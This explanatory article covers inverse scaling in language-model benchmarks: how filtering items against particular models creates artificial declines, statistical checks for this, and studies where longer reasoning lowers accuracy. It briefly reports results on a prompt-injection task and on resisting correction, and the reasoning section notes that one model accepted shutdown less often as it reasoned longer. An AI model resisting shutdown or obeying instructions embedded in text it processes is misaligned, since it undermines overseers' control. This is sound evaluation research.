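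The near-perfect score on Modus Tollens is weak evidence of logical understanding. PaLM-1B, which nobody would expect to understand formal logic, also got every item right. A model can do this just by favoring "Yes". To distinguish understanding from this bias, the test would also need invalid arguments, where the correct answer is "No".

Memo Trap, by contrast, is the best example among the eleven tasks of a decline that continued in a much stronger model. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model, even though PaLM had improved slightly at its largest size. A flaw in the task's design may contribute to the decline. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model could pick the famous word and then continue with a new ending. But that is possible at every size, so it can't explain the decline unless larger models do this more often.

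Fine-tuning doesn't reliably help with this kind of failure. On Resisting Correction, GPT-3 and Anthropic's models declined more steeply after training to follow instructions or to satisfy human preferences. Fine-tuned models also had the worst losses at large scale on Prompt Injection, possibly because they are better at following instructions and the text they should only repeat contains one.

If PaLM's losses on Prompt Injection are in natural logarithms, they correspond to a typical probability for the correct continuation of about 74% at 1B, 11% at 62B and 18% at 540B. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the 540B figure to around 69%. McKenzie and colleagues still expect this weakness to persist with scale, because standard training doesn't distinguish instructions from the text they apply to. They suggest marking the different parts of the input so that a model can learn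 to tell them apart. Since the task measures loss, some of the decline could come from larger models becoming more confident in the same wrong continuation.

Redefine shows that testing a limited range of model sizes can miss declines as well as exaggerate them. Its first-round version combined eight kinds of instruction, one of which told the model to treat the division sign as a digit. On those items, the three PaLM models up to 62B scored 100%, 98% and 99%, but PaLM-540B scored 29%. An evaluator who stopped near GPT-3's compute would have missed the drop. When the prompt included an example with written reasoning, PaLM-540B answered all of these items correctly.

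## How to tell a selection artifact from a real decline

The main cases differ in what the builders selected, which models they used to do it, and how other models scored.

| Case | Selected | Selected using | Place in the sampled range | Held-out models | Larger or later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | About half of the questions | GPT-3-175B | Largest in its family | GPT-Neo/J declined | LLaMA rose with size |
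| HellaSwag | Wrong answer options | BERT-Large | Near the small end of GPT-3's range | No decline | GPT-3 rose at every step |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | Six leading models of 2024 | At the top | No decline reported | Top score rose from 8% to 65% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs | Two ResNet-50 classifiers | Between the weakest and the strongest | No decline | Rose steeply |
| Ukrainian judges' exam, question text hidden | Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Outside the Llama family | Llama 70B scored below 8B | GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% |
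| Inverse Scaling Prize | 11 of 99 tasks | Four sizes of GPT-3 | The whole GPT-3 range | Most series declined | PaLM-540B beat PaLM-62B on eight of eleven |

A decline in held-out models doesn't rule out selection. Held-out models did worse with size in three of these cases, but on the judges' exam the reversal was an artifact, because Llama 70B leads on the full pool. A later rise isn't proof of selection, since newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size.

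### Tests for an effect of filtering, strongest first

The best protection is a random part of the item pool that the builder sets aside before running any model on it. TruthfulQA had no such set. If scores fall with model size on the filtered part and rise on the unfiltered part, the filter caused the reversal. This comparison detects any effect of the filter on the trend, including a shift towards items that are hard for all models. It does not detect bias in the pool itself, such as items all written with one model's mistakes in mind.

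Builders who have already filtered can get much of the same benefit by scoring a random sample of the discarded items. For the judges' exam, Ovcharov sampled 200 of the 3,862 discarded questions. That was enough to estimate that Llama 70B leads Llama 8B by about 5 points on the whole pool, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

If the discarded items are no longer available, people who haven't seen any model's answers can write new ones from the same instructions. If performance declines similarly on the new items, the filtering of the original questions can't be the cause. This test also helps detect whether task authors tuned their examples, and models can't have seen the new items in training. But the new writers may produce easier or clearer items, and if the instructions target one model's known weaknesses, the new items will target them too. The unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA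 are a weak version of this test, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after seeing GPT-3-175B's errors.

Testing a held-out family avoids bias from errors that only the filter model makes, but not from errors that the family shares with it. Phang and colleagues found an extra penalty for models that share the filter model's pretrained base, so close relatives don't count as held out. Choosing another developer's models may not be enough either, as the Llama reversal showed. If a family's larger models agree with the filter model more than its smaller ones do, filtering can lower the larger models' scores more, so evaluators should measure this agreement before they call a family independent.

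Dropping the filter model from the plot requires no new data and shows whether the trend depends on that one point. In the three-model example, removing L turns the false U into a rise from S to X. On TruthfulQA, most of GPT-3's decline remains without the 175B model. But the filter model is usually the largest in its family, so removing it also removes the evidence about the top of the size range. The remaining models may also share some of its errors.

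Running the filter model again on the finished test is the weakest check. It detects only bad luck in the answers used for filtering, and it can't detect even that if the model gives the same answer every time. TruthfulQA passes this check because Lin and colleagues filtered on random samples and then graded a separate, most likely answer, and GPT-3-175B still did much worse on the filtered questions.

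When people select whole tasks, the equivalent of an unfiltered pool is a list of every task anyone tried, along with each task's trend. New items and held-out families help here too, for the same reasons.

### Tests for whether a decline will continue

A real decline can still be temporary. The direct way to check is to test larger models in the same family with the same prompts and scoring, which would reveal a U-shaped trend if performance starts to recover just beyond the sizes already tested. As the PaLM results showed, testing a larger model from a different family doesn't isolate the effect of scale, and a result at one size doesn't guarantee the direction of change at the next.

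A prediction made before anyone sees the scores is better evidence about the cause. The researcher names the distractor or habit that should lower scores, writes a task around it, and states the direction of the trend and the scale at which it should turn. This also protects against the winner's curse. Predicting the direction alone is fairly easy. If the sampled range covers five tenfold steps of compute, a blind guess about which step contains the turning point will be right about one time in five. Three correct guesses in a row would happen by luck less than 1% of the time, provided the researcher also publishes the failures. Even then, the scores might turn at the predicted scale for a different reason.

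### Filter models that distort less

People building a hard test can choose a filter that distorts the scaling trend less. The table compares several filtering rules on the earlier pool of 1,000 items, using one draw from each filter model and fresh answers for the final scores.

| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | S | L | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
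| L gets it wrong | 400 | 41.3% | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| S and L both get it wrong | 235 | 41.1% | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| One of the two, picked at random for each item, gets it wrong | 475 | 43.2% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
| At least one of the two gets it wrong | 715 | 43.8% | 53.1% | 76.5% |

Adding a small model to the filter makes the false dip slightly deeper if the builder keeps only items that both models get wrong, because that rule removes even more easy items. *KMMMU* and Humanity's Last Exam used strict rules of this kind. Under the two milder rules, L stays ahead of S, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 6 or 9.

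Filtering against both a small and a large model can also create a new artifact that looks like inverted-U scaling. If each model has lasting weaknesses of its own, the filter lowers scores at both ends of the curve but not in the middle. If the builder uses the strict rule and reuses the answers from the filtering step, both models score exactly zero.

Filtering with several unrelated models reduces the score penalty for each. Suppose the builder randomly assigns each item to one of k filter models and drops it if that model answers correctly. Any model's score then falls by its average covariance with the k filter models, divided by the share of items that survive. For a filter model, one of those k covariances is its own variance, so with five filter models its particular weaknesses get a fifth of the weight they would have if it were the only filter. The other covariances reflect difficulty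 and errors that the models share, which averaging doesn't remove. If all five are the best models of the same year, the filter still mainly affects the strongest models.

A benchmark builder who filtered against several models can rescore each model family on only the items that would have passed the filter without that family, as Burkert and colleagues did for *M-GATE*. This removes a family's direct influence on its own test, but the other filter models may share its weaknesses.

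### Comparing the gaps, with numbers

TruthfulQA's two batches may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the filter, so a low score on the filtered batch isn't enough to show a filter effect. GPT-J is a good held-out model to use as a baseline because it scored almost the same as GPT-3-175B on the unfiltered questions.

| Model | Unfiltered (380) | Filtered (437) | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
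|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B (filter model) | 0.284 | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.029 |
| GPT-J (held out) | 0.287 | 0.238 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

The filter model's gap is 0.092 larger than GPT-J's. The overlap between the four largest models' answers, described earlier, implies an average correlation of about 0.17 between pairs of models. With that correlation, the standard error of the difference is 0.038, compared with √(0.029² + 0.031²) ≈ 0.042 if the two models' answers were unrelated. The difference is therefore about 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% range from roughly 0.02 to 0.17. GPT-J's gap may include errors it shares with GPT-3-175B, so the difference measures only how much more the filter model lost than a similar model did.

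The result depends on the baseline. GPT-3-350M has a gap of 0.090, which is 0.050 smaller than the 175B model's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.044. The comparison with GPT-J tests whether the filter penalised its own model, while the comparison with GPT-3-350M estimates how much the filter changed the slope of the GPT-3 curve. The evidence for a penalty is therefore stronger than for a change in slope. An evaluator should choose the baseline before looking at the scores, or average over several.

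To plan a test like this, let d be the smallest difference in gaps worth detecting. For each batch, let D be the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two models' scores. The number of items needed in each batch is:

n = 7.85 × (D for unfiltered items + D for filtered items) ÷ d²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. With a correlation of 0.17, the two values of D are about 0.34 and 0.25. Detecting a five-point difference (d = 0.05) then takes about 1,860 items in each batch, or 3,700 in total, more than four times as many as TruthfulQA has. With only TruthfulQA's items, the method can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. If both models score near 50% and their answers are unrelated, detecting a five-point difference takes about 3,140 items per batch.

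### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

These tests also apply to a newer kind of inverse scaling, measured against the amount of reasoning instead of model size. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy.

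Gema and colleagues were looking for declines, so the winner's curse could affect their choice of tasks, but they also report many tasks where accuracy didn't decline. Three models showed no decline on four sets of school arithmetic problems, and their accuracy was mostly flat or rising on nine of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The team concluded that existing tests didn't capture the problem, and assembled five main tasks to find conditions that trigger it.

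Two of these, Misleading Math and Misleading Python, consist of trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code between the facts and the question. A third consists of equally trivial questions disguised as famous paradoxes. In Grades Regression, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such as study time and sleep. Zebra Puzzles are logic puzzles from an existing test.

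Gema and colleagues tested nine models, three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, plus DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. In the controlled setup, they set a reasoning budget in the prompt and instructed the model to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they used low, medium and high settings instead. In the natural setup, they set no budget, sampled five responses per question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across ranks.

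| Task | Declined in the controlled setup | Declined in the natural setup |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | All three Claude models | Seven of nine, all but o3 and o3-mini |
| Misleading Python | All three Claude models and Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, with minor drops in two others |
| Grades Regression, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini |
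| Zebra Puzzles | No clear decline | All nine |

In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on Misleading Math and to about 80% on Misleading Python. The largest drop was in the natural setup, where R1 fell from 70% to 30% on Misleading Math questions with five distractors.

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions about safety-related behaviour. Most trends were flat or noisy, and they highlight the Survival Instinct set because it had a clear one. On that set, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned longer. With nine models and 15 sets, they had 135 trends to choose from. But a 13-point drop on 953 questions is more than five standard errors if the questions are independent, which is too large to explain as measurement noise, even after picking the clearest trend. Choosing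 the clearest trend does limit the conclusion to this model and this set, especially since o3 moved the other way, from 72% to 76%.

### A selection effect in ranking answers by length

Ranking five responses to the same question keeps the question's difficulty constant, but the attempts can still differ in other ways. A model that gets confused during one attempt may write more and also answer wrongly, even if the extra writing doesn't cause the error.

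Suppose 20% of a model's responses are confused. Confused responses are always longer than clear ones and are right half the time, while clear responses are always right. The shortest of five responses is almost never confused, so its accuracy is nearly 100%. The longest is confused 67% of the time, so its accuracy is 66%. Accuracy falls by a third from the shortest to the longest response, although length caused none of the errors.

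The controlled setup avoids this problem because the experimenters assign the budgets and average over all the answers at each budget. As this explanation predicts, accuracy on Zebra Puzzles fell with length for all nine models in the natural setup, but several improved when given larger budgets in the controlled setup. Gema and colleagues instead suggest that models left to choose their own reasoning length are more likely to explore without focus and doubt correct deductions. Both explanations may be true, and the natural results alone can't separate them. R1's drop from 70% to 30% is similarly uncertain, because its accuracy on Misleading Math showed no clear trend in the controlled setup.

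The drops in the Claude models' accuracy on the counting tasks are better evidence that reasoning itself lowers accuracy. Telling a model to use every token in its budget is unnatural, but accuracy on Misleading Math still fell for all three Claude models when the prompt said they didn't need to use them all.

### How the reasoning result does on the tests

The result passes the tests for item filtering. Gema and colleagues generated the counting questions from templates, drew the students from a public dataset, and describe no step that removed items a model got right. There is therefore no filter model to drop from the plot, and repeated sampling for every condition guards against lucky single answers. However, the item counts overstate the evidence. All 2,500 questions in Misleading Math have the answer 2, so they are far from independent. Models also start near 100% on them, so their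 accuracy has almost no room to rise.

In the controlled setup, only the Claude models declined on Misleading Math. The two Qwen models improved, and OpenAI's stayed near perfect. Many of the researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and if they drafted the task on Claude models, this pattern could partly reflect that choice. It could equally reflect a real weakness of the Claude models.

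Results on new items only partly support a real decline. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and R1 also declined on the disguised paradoxes in the controlled setup. But with distractors about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy, accuracy on the counting questions dropped by at most about 2 points, so the decline depends on the kind of distractor.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural setup on different benchmarks. Without distractors, accuracy fell with length on two benchmarks and rose on two others. With misleading passages added, it fell with length for every model on every benchmark. This replicates the earlier finding, but the study also ranks five answers by length, so the same pattern could appear if attempts where the model was confused were both longer and less accurate.

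Studies of later models don't find a general decline. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. Longer reasoning mostly didn't change accuracy, even when o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. On one benchmark, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The study used different tasks from Gema and colleagues, so it tests how widely the effect applies, not whether it persists on the counting questions.

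*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) gives some evidence that the effect depends on model size. It tested whether models can ignore distracting instructions inside a reference text. With reasoning switched off, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones. Switching reasoning on hurt Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters and helped only larger ones. Those larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, so size may not be the only reason they benefited.

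Gema and colleagues tested some of their explanations. They wrote the disguised paradoxes because they suspected that familiar wording makes models expect a hard problem. Models often named the paradox and tried to solve it. On Grades Regression, Claude Opus 4's predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Adding example students to the prompt removed the decline for every model except o3-mini. These results support the proposed causes, but the researchers didn't predict a reasoning length at which accuracy would recover. In the controlled setup, the Claude 4 models' accuracy on Zebra Puzzles rose, fell and then recovered at the longest lengths, so a shorter range of reasoning budgets could have shown only a rise or only a fall.

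The most useful further test would be to stop a model's reasoning at preset points within a single attempt and ask for an answer each time, which would show whether a correct answer turns into a wrong one as the attempt continues. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks answer changes on individual problems and reports that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates extra reasoning that only wastes tokens from extra reasoning that makes answers worse. Applying these methods to Misleading Math would show how much of R1's 40-point drop comes from reasoning too long and how much from attempts that had gone wrong early.
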